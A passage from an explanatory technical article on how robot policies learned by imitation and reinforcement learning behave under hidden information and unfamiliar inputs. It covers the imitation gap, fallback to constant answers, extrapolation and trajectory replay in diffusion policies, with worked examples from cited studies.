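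The teacher passes narrow posts at 10 cm and wide posts at 20 cm, but the student cannot sense the width. A student trained to minimize squared error outputs 15 cm and hits every wide post. With a collision penalty of 100 points, its total penalty averages 65 points, while reinforcement learning with the same limited sensors could have found the 20 cm route, which has a total penalty of 20. A robot that helps people dress can have a related problem if its training combines several policies that each learned a different range of arm poses.

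Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between what the teacher does and what the student can learn from it the imitation gap. They prove that, under ideal training, the student's policy is

π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o ]

where *s* is the full state and f(s) is the part of it that the student observes. In their setting, a policy is a list of probabilities for separate actions such as "left" and "right", so the formula averages probabilities and not movements. If the teacher goes left in half of the states that look alike to the student and right in the other half, the student goes left half of the time. It does not drive straight ahead.

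Choosing at random can still be a poor way to act. In one of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a row of squares with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only nearby squares. The best student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. If the training states are equally likely to belong to either goal, the imitating student steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it has to get nine squares from the middle to see an end. This takes 9 steps in a straight line and an average of 9² = 81 steps at random.

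Imitation can also lead to a harmful choice that neither the teacher nor a well-informed student would make. In one task, a door that opens with a code hides a reward of 1. Of the remaining doors, one hides a reward of 2 and the others a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it, so it never demonstrates the code. The student picks at random among the doors without a code. With four doors, its expected reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. When Weihs and colleagues ran this task, the best imitation method scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning scored 0, better than imitation but short of the 1 available behind the coded door.

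To measure the effect of the gap, the researchers varied how far the teacher and the student could see in a two-dimensional version of the search task. They trained 25 students for each combination. Students performed almost optimally if the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse if it saw even slightly further. But the largest gaps were not consistently the most harmful.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, adjusts the training objective for each state. An auxiliary network predicts the teacher's actions from the student's observations. The student mostly imitates where these predictions are accurate and learns mostly from reward where they are not, because the teacher must then be using information that the student lacks. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where *d* measures the disagreement between the auxiliary network and the teacher, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows.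 ADVISOR earned the full 1 point in the door task. In a realistic 3D simulator, it reached given coordinates in 88.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.7 for imitation and 79.0 for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a type of object, reinforcement learning succeeded in 31.6 per cent of attempts, ADVISOR in 29.9 and imitation in 13.6. The tests covered mainly navigation, where software can easily calculate the teacher's shortest path.

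Engineers can also change the teacher. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) describes how Warrington and colleagues constrained the teacher so that imitating it gives the student the best policy its own sensors allow. In the post example, such a teacher would pass every post at 20 cm, even though it has the information to pass narrow posts more closely. According to *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), this method must train the teacher from scratch alongside the student, so it cannot use one that is already trained.

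Another approach gives the full information only to the critic, the network that predicts returns during training. The critic scores the student's actions but doesn't suggest any. At the posts, a critic that sees the width would give 15 cm a penalty of 15 for a narrow post and 115 for a wide one, and the student would learn to use 20 cm. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared this approach with training a student to copy an expert that had full information. The copying student learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses the same approach for policies that must search for information, and argues that the critic needs the extra input because a standard way of training it otherwise fails.

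### Hidden properties of the simulated world

Domain randomisation varies values such as friction and load, but the policy usually receives none of them, like the robot that cannot see the width of the post. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such randomisation in effect makes a task partially observable, meaning that the observation leaves out something that matters for choosing an action.

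The policy's behaviour then depends on the reward. If the reward penalises squared deviations, the policy may settle on the mean, as with the speed of 0.6 metres per second. If it penalises failures heavily, the policy is more likely to be cautious, as with the 20 cm detour round every post. Shi, Chen and colleagues note in *Beyond Imitation* that domain randomisation often needs careful tuning to avoid overly conservative policies, which suggests that it does not simply average the best actions for each world.

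Memory can reduce the problem, because a robot that remembers how far its foot just slipped can estimate the friction and adjust its next step. PointWalker's policy receives about a tenth of a second of joint measurements, which might reveal a slipping foot but not the width of a post the robot hasn't reached yet.

### Few training worlds, many possible ones

Even with perfect sensors, a robot can be uncertain because it has trained on too few examples to be sure of interpreting new ones correctly. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the enclosure, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map. In new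 zoos, the map is the worse choice if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of them.

Ghosh and colleagues call this situation an epistemic POMDP. POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", the standard mathematical model of a task with hidden information, and "epistemic" refers to limits of knowledge. Here the hidden information is which of many possible worlds the robot is in. Let *D* be everything the training worlds revealed, and let P(M | D) be the probability that a possible world *M* is the real one, given *D*. The expected return of a policy in use is then

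J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in world *M*. This is again an average of returns. It covers the worlds that are compatible with the training data, whereas ordinary training covers only the worlds that the robot actually experienced.

The best policy under this formula may take an action that is not the best one in any possible world. Suppose a robot has seen so few posts that it cannot tell whether an unfamiliar one needs an offset of 10 cm or 20 cm, and both are equally likely. It can slow down and measure the post for a penalty of 2 points, which brings its total penalty to 12 or 22, an average of 17. Going straight to the right offset would give a lower penalty in either world, but without measuring, the robot's best option is to use 20 cm every time, for a penalty of 20.

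The best policy also generally uses memory, because what happens during an attempt provides evidence about the world. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with an image recognition task in which an agent guessed the item of clothing in a picture until it was right, losing one point for each wrong answer. An agent trained with DQN kept repeating its first guess, so it never recovered if that guess was wrong. Two other agents, one that ruled out wrong answers and one that guessed at random after its first mistake, scored higher on new images, although all three did equally well in training.

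In this task, an agent without memory does best by choosing its guesses at random. If answer *y* is correct with probability p_y and the agent gives it with probability q_y each time, it needs an average of 1/q_y guesses when *y* is correct. The average over all answers is the sum of p_y/q_y, which is smallest when q_y is proportional to the square root of p_y. With two possible answers at 90 and 10 per cent, the agent should give the likelier one 75 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.6 wrong guesses. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses can rule them out, which lowers the average to 0.1. Neither agent blends the two answers, and a robot unsure which side of an obstacle is open would likewise do better to try one side than to drive between them.

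Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy uses the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. Averaging the four policies' probabilities instead led to a lower score on new levels of a maze game.

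There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to robots. The formula gives the expected return in use only if the assumed range of possible worlds is right. If that range contains no post that needs 30 cm, the best policy under the formula can still hit one every time. LEEP uses just four policies to represent all possible worlds, which Ghosh and colleagues call a crude approximation. The games also offered 15 separate actions instead of continuous movements. Ruling out wrong answers assumes that mistakes are tolerable, which is not true of a blow to a person's arm. Some researchers deliberately build policies that act randomly on unfamiliar input, but policies don't do this automatically.

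The theory describes the best policy for an uncertain robot, but ordinary training may produce a quite different one. In the image task, the DQN agent acted as confidently on new images as on familiar ones, rather than hedging or falling back on an average.

### Unseen objects and starting poses on a real arm

If reinforcement learning made policies act in an average way, they might perform poorly with unfamiliar objects. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the group's workshop paper, compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which continues to train an existing policy on demonstrations. The group used the vision-language-action model π0.5 to control a real arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a bowl.

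One policy learned from 50 real demonstrations. Another learned from the same demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The third began with both sets and then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning, with the objective

L_total = L_RL + β · L_SFT

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_SFT is the imitation loss on the real demonstrations, and β sets how strongly the policy must keep matching those demonstrations.

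The demonstrations used toy fruit and vegetables. The unseen objects belonged to new categories and had irregular shapes, such as bowls and gloves. For the unseen starting poses, the researchers moved the gripper 5 cm in one of five directions and turned it by 30 degrees. The workshop version gives the success rates:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
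| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

The policy with reinforcement learning did best in every column. With unseen objects, its success rate fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 37.5 for the policy trained on both sets of demonstrations. With unseen starting poses, the drops were similar, at 11.3 and 13.8 points, so the simulated demonstrations may account for most of the improved robustness there.

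Part of the advantage could come from better simulated data rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Shi and colleagues tested this by having a policy trained with reinforcement learning generate movements in simulation, then using those movements for supervised fine-tuning. In a drawer-opening task, this raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, while direct reinforcement learning reached 65 per cent. In a similar test with the bowl, supervised fine-tuning reached 75.0 per cent and direct reinforcement learning 81.3 per cent. Both tests used familiar conditions, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning itself contributed with unseen objects.

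Practice in simulation was not enough without real data. Without real demonstrations in either stage, the policy succeeded in only 6.3 per cent of attempts on the real arm. A policy trained in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds reached 10.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method, and the starting-pose test covered just 20 combinations of object and pose, so differences of a few points mean little.

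The comparison is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a policy worse at handling unfamiliar situations, but it did not test obstacle avoidance. The simulated reward for π0.5 in this task covered grasping and placing the object, with no penalty for collisions. On the real arm, an attempt failed if the gripper missed the object, dropped it or released it outside the bowl. Shi and colleagues do not report whether the arm, when it missed, was aiming between two good grasps or repeating a grasp that suited a toy vegetable.

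## Falling back to one constant answer

A policy might also produce an average movement because an obstacle is so unfamiliar that the camera image hardly affects the network's output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that the outputs of networks that process images and text tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without using its input.

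Kang and colleagues call that answer the optimal constant solution. For N training examples with correct answers y₁ to y_N and a loss ℒ, it is

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) · Σ ℒ(f, yᵢ)

This is an ordinary training loss with a single fixed output *f* in place of the network. With squared error, the best constant, *f*\*, is the average of all recorded actions across all situations, whereas the conditional mean averages only the actions recorded for one observation. "Optimal" means only that no other constant has a lower training loss, so *f*\* can still be an action that no operator chose.

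### The constant depends on the loss

Suppose the robot learns from recordings of an operator driving down a corridor. In 40 per cent of them, a post stands in the middle with a wall to its right, so the operator has to pass on the left, at −15 cm. In another 30 per cent there is no post, and the operator drives straight ahead at 0 cm. In the remaining 30 per cent the wall is to the left of the post, and the operator passes at +15 cm. The sensors show which case applies, so the recordings don't conflict, and a policy that uses its sensors can match all of them. A policy that ignores its sensors can only give one constant answer, and which constant is best depends on the loss.

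| Training loss | Best constant | Result at a post in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −1.5 cm | Collision |
| Absolute error | 0 cm | Collision |
| Cross-entropy, always the most probable action | −15 cm | Clears the post, but hits any wall on the left |
| Gaussian output | −1.5 cm, standard deviation 12.5 cm | Collision if the robot uses the centre of the curve |

For the squared error, the constant is the mean, 0.4·(−15) + 0.3·0 + 0.3·15 = −1.5 cm. For the absolute error, it is the median, which is 0 cm because the lowest 40 per cent of the offsets are −15 cm and the next 30 per cent are 0 cm.

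Cross-entropy is the usual loss for choosing among separate options, here the three offsets. The network gives each option a probability, and the loss is low when the recorded option has a high probability. The best constant probabilities are each option's share of the data, which are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. A greedy policy, which always takes the most probable option, goes left every time. A policy that picks at random according to the probabilities drives straight into the post 30 per cent of the time.

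With a Gaussian output, the network gives the centre μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve, and the loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constant centre is again the mean. The best variance is the average squared distance from the mean, 0.4·13.5² + 0.3·1.5² + 0.3·16.5² = 155.25, so σ is about 12.5 cm. If the robot draws its offset at random from this curve, it hits the post about 57 per cent of the time.

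The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists squared error, absolute error, hinge loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence as options for behaviour cloning, and all of the losses above except the Gaussian one closely resemble one of these. Two policies trained on the same recordings with different losses could therefore fall back to different actions, and one of those actions might not be an average in any ordinary sense. The fallback action also depends on the mix of recordings. If 60 per cent of them showed an empty corridor, the greedy policy would also fall back to 0 cm and hit the post.

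### The evidence from images and text

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on less familiar data. Some changes were artificial, such as noise or blur. For the natural changes, networks trained on photographs of objects had to classify sketches, and networks trained on images of skin lesions received images of patients from other countries. The rule linking an input to its correct answer stayed the same in every test.

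The networks had three kinds of task. Some classified inputs and were trained with cross-entropy. Others predicted the reward for each possible answer, including not answering, and were trained with squared error. The rest estimated continuous quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph, using a Gaussian output. Most were convolutional networks, the standard type for images, but the network for the reviews was a transformer, the type used in current language models.

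The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. Their out-of-distribution score is the average probability that this classifier correctly assigns a test input to the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

They also measured how far each prediction was from the optimal constant solution and averaged these distances over the test set. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, for probability predictions and the squared distance for reward predictions. Averaging the distances is stricter than averaging the predictions first. For example, offsets of −20 and +17 cm average −1.5 cm, though neither is close to that value.

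As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, types of network and kinds of change, with five training runs for each. With the Gaussian output, the predicted standard deviation grew as the images became less familiar, so unfamiliar inputs do not simply make every output shrink towards zero.

The score is only a rough guide to how hard an input is. A test set containing only one common kind of training image would score high because the classifier could easily recognise it, but the network would probably handle it well. The result for product reviews may also be biased. To amplify the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain about such inputs, so the selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

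### How the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal φ by a matrix of weights W, adds constants *b* called bias terms, and applies a simple function σ:

φ_next = σ(W·φ + b)

Here σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias terms are the same for every input, so only W·φ depends on the scene.

Kang and colleagues found that trained weight matrices are often approximately low-rank, so they respond strongly to only a few of the directions in which a signal can vary. Suppose a layer passes on the first of two numbers and discards the second. A familiar view produces the signal (10, 1), and the layer passes on 10. An unfamiliar view produces (1, 10), which is equally strong, but the layer passes on only 1. If this also happens in later layers, little of the input remains and the bias terms largely determine the output.

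In the corridor, a squared-error policy has a constant of −1.5 cm. When a familiar scene has the right-hand route open, the output has to shift by 16.5 cm to reach +15 cm. If an unfamiliar post halves the signal in each of four layers, and the output shifts in proportion to the signal, the shift shrinks to a sixteenth, or about 1 cm. The policy then outputs roughly −0.5 cm, and the robot hits the post. The robot has 5 cm to spare at +15 cm, so it hits the post once the output has moved only about 30 per cent of the way back to the constant.

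The researchers checked each part of this explanation in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, W·φ shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew from layer to layer. A smaller share of the signal lay in the directions to which the weights responded most. They then calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the constants, and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same trends with sketches and other artistic renditions.

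### What the theorems prove

The mathematical results in the same work cover much simpler networks, which consist of weight matrices and ReLU functions without bias terms. These networks sort inputs of limited size into two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Training uses the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)) and infinitely small steps.

Kang and colleagues prove that if the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ, and there are enough examples, then the average signal from familiar inputs at each layer is very likely to be at least an amount roughly proportional to γ.

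For unfamiliar inputs, they prove an upper limit. Training of this kind favours small weights, and in deep, wide networks this pushes every weight matrix towards rank one, so that it responds to essentially one direction. Suppose that in some layer the part of the unfamiliar signal along that direction has an average size of at most ε. The average size of the final output is then at most about

C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

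where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. As L grows, the second term approaches 1 instead of 0. The theorem therefore limits the output but does not force it to vanish, even if ε is zero. Training examples need only have an output of at least 1, so the formula alone does not establish that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller outputs than familiar ones. The measurements are better evidence for that.

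Another result covers a network with one bias term added to the last layer. After training, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution. The proof does not show that they do, and none of these theorems covers a network that outputs continuous movements.

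### Exceptions and normalisation

In an appendix, Kang and colleagues report two cases in which the outputs moved away from the constant. One involved adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network fail. Adversarial digits produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits in every layer. This may have happened because the calculation aligns the changes with the network's weights, which is the opposite of what happens in the proposed mechanism.

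The other exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. When the researchers blurred the faces, its predictions moved towards the constant. But when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, its predicted ages rose, moving further from the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

An unfamiliar obstacle could mislead a robot in the same way. If a policy has learned to steer left when there are strong vertical edges on the right, a strange object with many such edges might make it turn left even more sharply instead of falling back to the constant answer. Predicting what the policy does would therefore require knowing which learned features the object triggers, as well as how unfamiliar it is.

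Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal and could in principle prevent it from fading. Layer normalisation does this separately for each input, so that the numbers in a layer have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Batch normalisation uses statistics from a whole group of inputs. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with either kind and in networks with neither.

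In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network, trained until the loss stops falling, within a limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

An output within a limit isn't necessarily close to the average. The limit that Ziomek and colleagues derive contains the number of training examples as a factor, so it can lie far above any recorded action, though they note that typical outputs may be much lower. In a small experiment in *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with sigmoid functions, which level off at both ends, to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The largest correct answer in this range is 9 and the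 average is 3. For inputs outside the range, the network did approach constants, but they were near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, far from the constant that minimises the training loss.

The number of inputs may explain part of the difference. That network received a single number, while Kang and colleagues studied images and text. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many inputs, most pairs of training examples point in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the conditions for runaway outputs unlikely. Robot data may not have this near-perpendicular property, because consecutive camera frames can be very similar.

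### From image classifiers to robots

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradient methods for later study. A search of research preprints found no later test of their hypothesis on a robot policy. The implications for robots are therefore mostly predictions from the hypothesis.

A policy cloned with a squared error is predicted to fall back to the mean recorded action, and the effect depends on what the action controls. If the policy steered by speed and turning rate, as the humanoid robot's policy does, left and right movements would probably cancel in the mean but forward speed would not. The robot would walk straight ahead, possibly into the object that caused the fallback. If the policy output target joint angles, as PointWalker's does, a constant output would hold the robot in one pose, and it would stop stepping.

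In Q-learning methods such as DQN, the predicted return for each action would fall back to that action's average return in the training data. The robot would always choose the action with the highest average, which could be a sharp turn. If the averages were close together, the choice might be nearly arbitrary. In a toy problem in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a network trained on almost optimal actions predicted nearly the same return for every action.

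For policy gradient methods such as PPO, the natural constant answer is the action, or mix of actions, that gets the best average return when the policy ignores its input. For the posts of unknown width, that was a cautious 20 cm when the collision penalty was high and 0 cm when it was low.

The closest later experiment used a language model. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues further trained the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on quiz questions, some of which required knowledge the original model lacked. They proposed that the model learns a "blind guess" for these questions, the answer or mix of answers with the lowest loss across all of them, and gives the same guess to unfamiliar questions later.

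In one test, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model's probabilities approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In another test, the researchers labelled unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model gave this answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of these labels at random over all questions, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity.

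When the researchers trained the model with PPO, its behavior again depended on the reward. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options was worth 0.25·2 − 0.75·3 = −1.75 points on average. Guessing was therefore better than declining to answer when declining also lost 3 points, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When declining lost no points, the model instead declined more often as questions became less familiar.

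This suggests that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can have a fallback shaped by its rewards. But the model gave single answers to questions, whereas a robot makes a long series of continuous movements. The cause may also differ, since the model learned its guess from unfamiliar examples in the training data, while the earlier explanation relies on a signal that fades in the network.

Vision-language-action models also start from a pretrained network. If they behave like Llama 2, their fallback would reflect only the demonstrations that were unfamiliar to that network. For example, if only the corridor recordings with an open right-hand route were unfamiliar, the policy would fall back to +15 cm, although the average of all recordings is −1.5 cm.

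Some work on robots and simulated agents is relevant to parts of the hypothesis. *ST-WAM* (2026) concerns robot models that predict future video along with actions. When the researchers changed a scene's appearance, the predicted video drifted towards content from the training scenes, though not necessarily towards a single average. This drift was observed in predicted images, so it is only indirect evidence about actions. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) assumes that policies trained by reinforcement learning act more randomly in unfamiliar states. That would be compatible with a fallback to a broad mix of actions, but increased randomness alone would not show which mix the policy was approaching.

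Policy networks may also lack the orderly internal structure that the proposed mechanism depends on. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) reports tests for a regular pattern in the last layer of such networks, based on the average signal for all states with the same best action. The pattern appeared in a small gridworld and a car-racing game, but not in the video games Breakout and Pong. These tests did not examine the fading signal, but their results are a reason to be careful about applying findings from classifiers to policies.

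### Where the comparison is weakest

Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs but give no minimum size. Some robots' inputs should be large enough. The humanoid's depth image has 780 pixels, almost as many as the 784 in the images of handwritten digits. The safety module's input of only eleven distances is much further from the tested conditions.

A more serious difference is that noise, blur and a change of artistic style affect the whole image, while a strange obstacle may occupy only a small part of it. The floor, the walls and the robot's joint readings can remain familiar and keep the signal strong. The policy might then act as if the obstacle were absent. In the corridor, it would output 0 cm, the correct action for an empty floor. This would look almost the same as a fallback to −1.5 cm, and both would end in a collision.

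A robot's actions also change what it observes next, unlike an image classifier's answers. If a constant action carries the robot towards the obstacle, the obstacle fills more of the image and the signal may fade further. If the action turns the robot away, the next image may be familiar again. So even if the hypothesis held for single images, it would not be enough to predict the robot's whole path.

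Engineers could test these explanations against each other. Suppose the robot passes a post at +15 cm in 80 per cent of the recordings and drives through an empty corridor at 0 cm in the other 20 per cent. Faced with an unfamiliar obstacle, a policy trained with squared error would output about 0 cm if it ignored only the obstacle, +15 cm if it repeated the usual detour, and +12 cm if it fell back to the constant answer. It would be good evidence for the hypothesis if this policy's output approached +12 cm as the obstacles became stranger, while the output of a policy trained with absolute error approached +15 cm.

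### Is a plausible answer more dangerous?

Rocha and colleagues accept that networks can fall back to a constant answer. They consider this likely when the outputs are probabilities, which must add up to one and so cannot grow without limit, when normalisation layers restrict the signal, and when inputs are unfamiliar and high-dimensional, which may leave little more than the bias terms to determine the output. A network that outputs unrestricted numbers from a few inputs, without normalisation, is more likely to produce extreme values. They argue that in both cases the network has failed to compute the correct rule.

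They consider the constant answer "in some respect the more dangerous" failure, because a plausible value in the middle of the range is less likely to raise suspicion than an extreme one. At the post, a program that rejects offsets beyond 25 cm would stop a command of 60 cm but accept one of −1.5 cm. A person watching might also see nothing unusual until the robot was too close to the post to stop.

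Rocha and colleagues argue this but do not test it, and for robots the argument depends on which safeguard would catch the extreme command. Without a limit on speed or force, a sudden extreme movement could injure someone before anyone noticed the error, whereas a robot moving at an average speed leaves more time to react. The argument is strongest for robots whose only protection is a check that each command lies within the normal range. A check on the robot's distance from its surroundings could catch either kind of failure, if the sensors detect the obstacle.

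## Extreme actions and repeated training movements

Extreme commands of this kind usually come from extrapolation, where a network applies a learned rule to inputs beyond those it was trained on. A policy can also respond to an unfamiliar scene with trajectory replay, repeating a movement from its training data that suits a different scene. Both responses can cause the same collision as an average movement, though neither is an average.

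### Outputs that keep growing

A network made of linear layers and ReLU functions divides its possible inputs into regions and follows a straight-line rule in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so, as Rocha and colleagues explain, the network continues its last straight line indefinitely, regardless of the correct output.

Suppose the usual post is 10 cm wide and the training posts were 10 to 14 cm wide. Operators were wary of the widest ones, so the network learned an offset of 15 cm plus 1.5 cm for every centimetre of width above 10:

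width 14 cm: 15 + 1.5 · 4 = 21 cm

width 50 cm: 15 + 1.5 · 40 = 75 cm

Extrapolation can make the offset too large, too small or exactly right, depending on the slope. If the robot is also 10 cm wide, the 50 cm obstacle blocks offsets up to 30 cm. With a slope of 1.5, the robot clears the obstacle easily but hits a wall 60 cm to the side. With a slope of 0.2, the offset would be 23 cm and the robot would hit the obstacle. With a slope of 0.5, the offset would be 35 cm, which keeps the usual clearance of 5 cm.

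Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this straight-line behaviour sets in quickly. Take any direction *v* in the space of inputs and move outwards from the origin to the point x₀ = t·v. As *t* grows, a further step of length *h* in the same direction changes the output by a fixed amount per unit:

f(x₀ + h·v) − f(x₀) → β_v · h

The slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction, and the deviation from it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Real policies meet none of these conditions exactly, but in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs outside the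 training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The theorem doesn't determine the slope of the line, which can be zero, so it doesn't rule out a constant output. It also concerns inputs that grow in a fixed direction, and has little bearing on unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, such as the thick post beside a wall.

Xu and colleagues also worked out that for the line to be correct, the true rule must be linear and the training data must extend in every direction around the origin. Networks learned linear rules well under these conditions but made much larger errors when one input had the same value throughout training or when some inputs were always negative. If every post in the training data had the same height, for example, the recordings would not determine how the policy should respond to a taller one.

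### Which policies extrapolate, and what limits do

Extrapolation requires an input that can go far outside its training range, such as a measured width, distance or joint velocity. Camera pixels have a fixed maximum brightness, so a strange image is usually a new pattern of ordinary values. This is one reason why extreme outputs are more likely when a policy uses a few measured inputs, and a constant output is more likely when it uses images. Normalisation layers also make a constant output more likely.

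The choice of function inside the network also affects how it extrapolates. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network's errors grew on both sides, even though GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks built from tanh, which levels off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the correct rule was itself a tanh curve and the training range was wide enough.

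Most robots only carry out actions within set limits. In the simulated tasks that Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes, an action consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1, six for a small movement of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The reinforcement learning policy in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* passes its output through tanh, which smoothly compresses values into the range between −1 and 1. Diffusion policies often have limits based on the training data. *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, describes a standard setting that rescales actions by the smallest and largest recorded values and clips samples during generation, which should keep each number close to its recorded range.

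Capping an extreme action makes it smaller but does not correct it. If the software caps the offset at 25 cm, the 75 cm command becomes 25 cm, and the robot hits the 50 cm obstacle that it would otherwise have cleared. If each action is a small movement, many maximum steps in a row can still carry the arm far from where it should be. Many recorded actions exactly at the limit are one sign that the policy is extrapolating and its outputs are being capped.

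### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

Replay produces no extreme values. The movement is smooth and has a normal size, because a person or a script once performed it.

This response is plausible because of how diffusion and flow-matching policies learn. If an observation has only one recorded action, every step from noise to action leads towards that action. This is usually the case, because two camera images almost never match exactly, even when the joint positions are the same. A network that fits the data perfectly would then reproduce the recorded action for each training observation. The loss does not determine what the network does for observations that fall between the training ones.

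He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that a diffusion policy in effect finds the most similar training image and recalls the movement stored with it. They trained a real robot arm to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations. The cup stood at evenly spaced positions, with an empty square in the middle of the area. Each position had only one demonstration, so the recordings contained no conflicting routes that could complicate the result. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the wrist.

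To measure replay, the researchers compared each movement with the closest training movement and the second closest:

S = 1 − d(output, closest) / d(closest, second closest)

Here *d* is the average distance between matching points on two movements. A score of 1 means an exact copy of a training movement, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between the two nearest training movements. If the nearest training routes at the post had offsets of 15 and 25 cm, an output of 16 cm would score 0.9 and an output of 20 cm would score 0.5.

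With the cup at a training position, the scores were close to 1. In the more informative tests, the cup was evenly between three or four training positions. Averaging the surrounding movements would have worked well there, because the resulting reach would end near the cup. The policy instead closely matched one of the recorded movements. If four training positions formed a square with 10 cm sides, repeating the movement for any one of them would aim about 7 cm away from the cup.

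The researchers then moved the cup gradually from a position at the edge until it was outside the fixed camera's view. The policy's movements still closely resembled training movements, even when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to return to the movements in one or two particular recordings.

These results do not entirely rule out a constant answer. A diffusion policy that ignored its images would minimize its loss by reproducing the whole mix of recorded movements. Each attempt would then repeat a randomly chosen recording and also score close to 1. But repeated attempts should then draw on all 30 recordings, so a return to only one or two fits a lookup table better.

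The score measures copying rather than success, and He and colleagues don't claim that the recalled movements were good. Replay may work as well as it does because the robot looks again after each short series of actions and can switch to a more suitable recording. In seven tests with added objects, altered lighting or replaced images, the cup stayed at a training position. The policy recalled the right movement in five of these tests and a wrong one in two.

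The researchers also built an actual lookup table, which compares compressed images and returns the stored movement. Both it and the diffusion policy grasped the cup at all 30 familiar positions. Recall is therefore enough for the task, but the diffusion policy may succeed for a different reason.

### Replay depends on the amount of data

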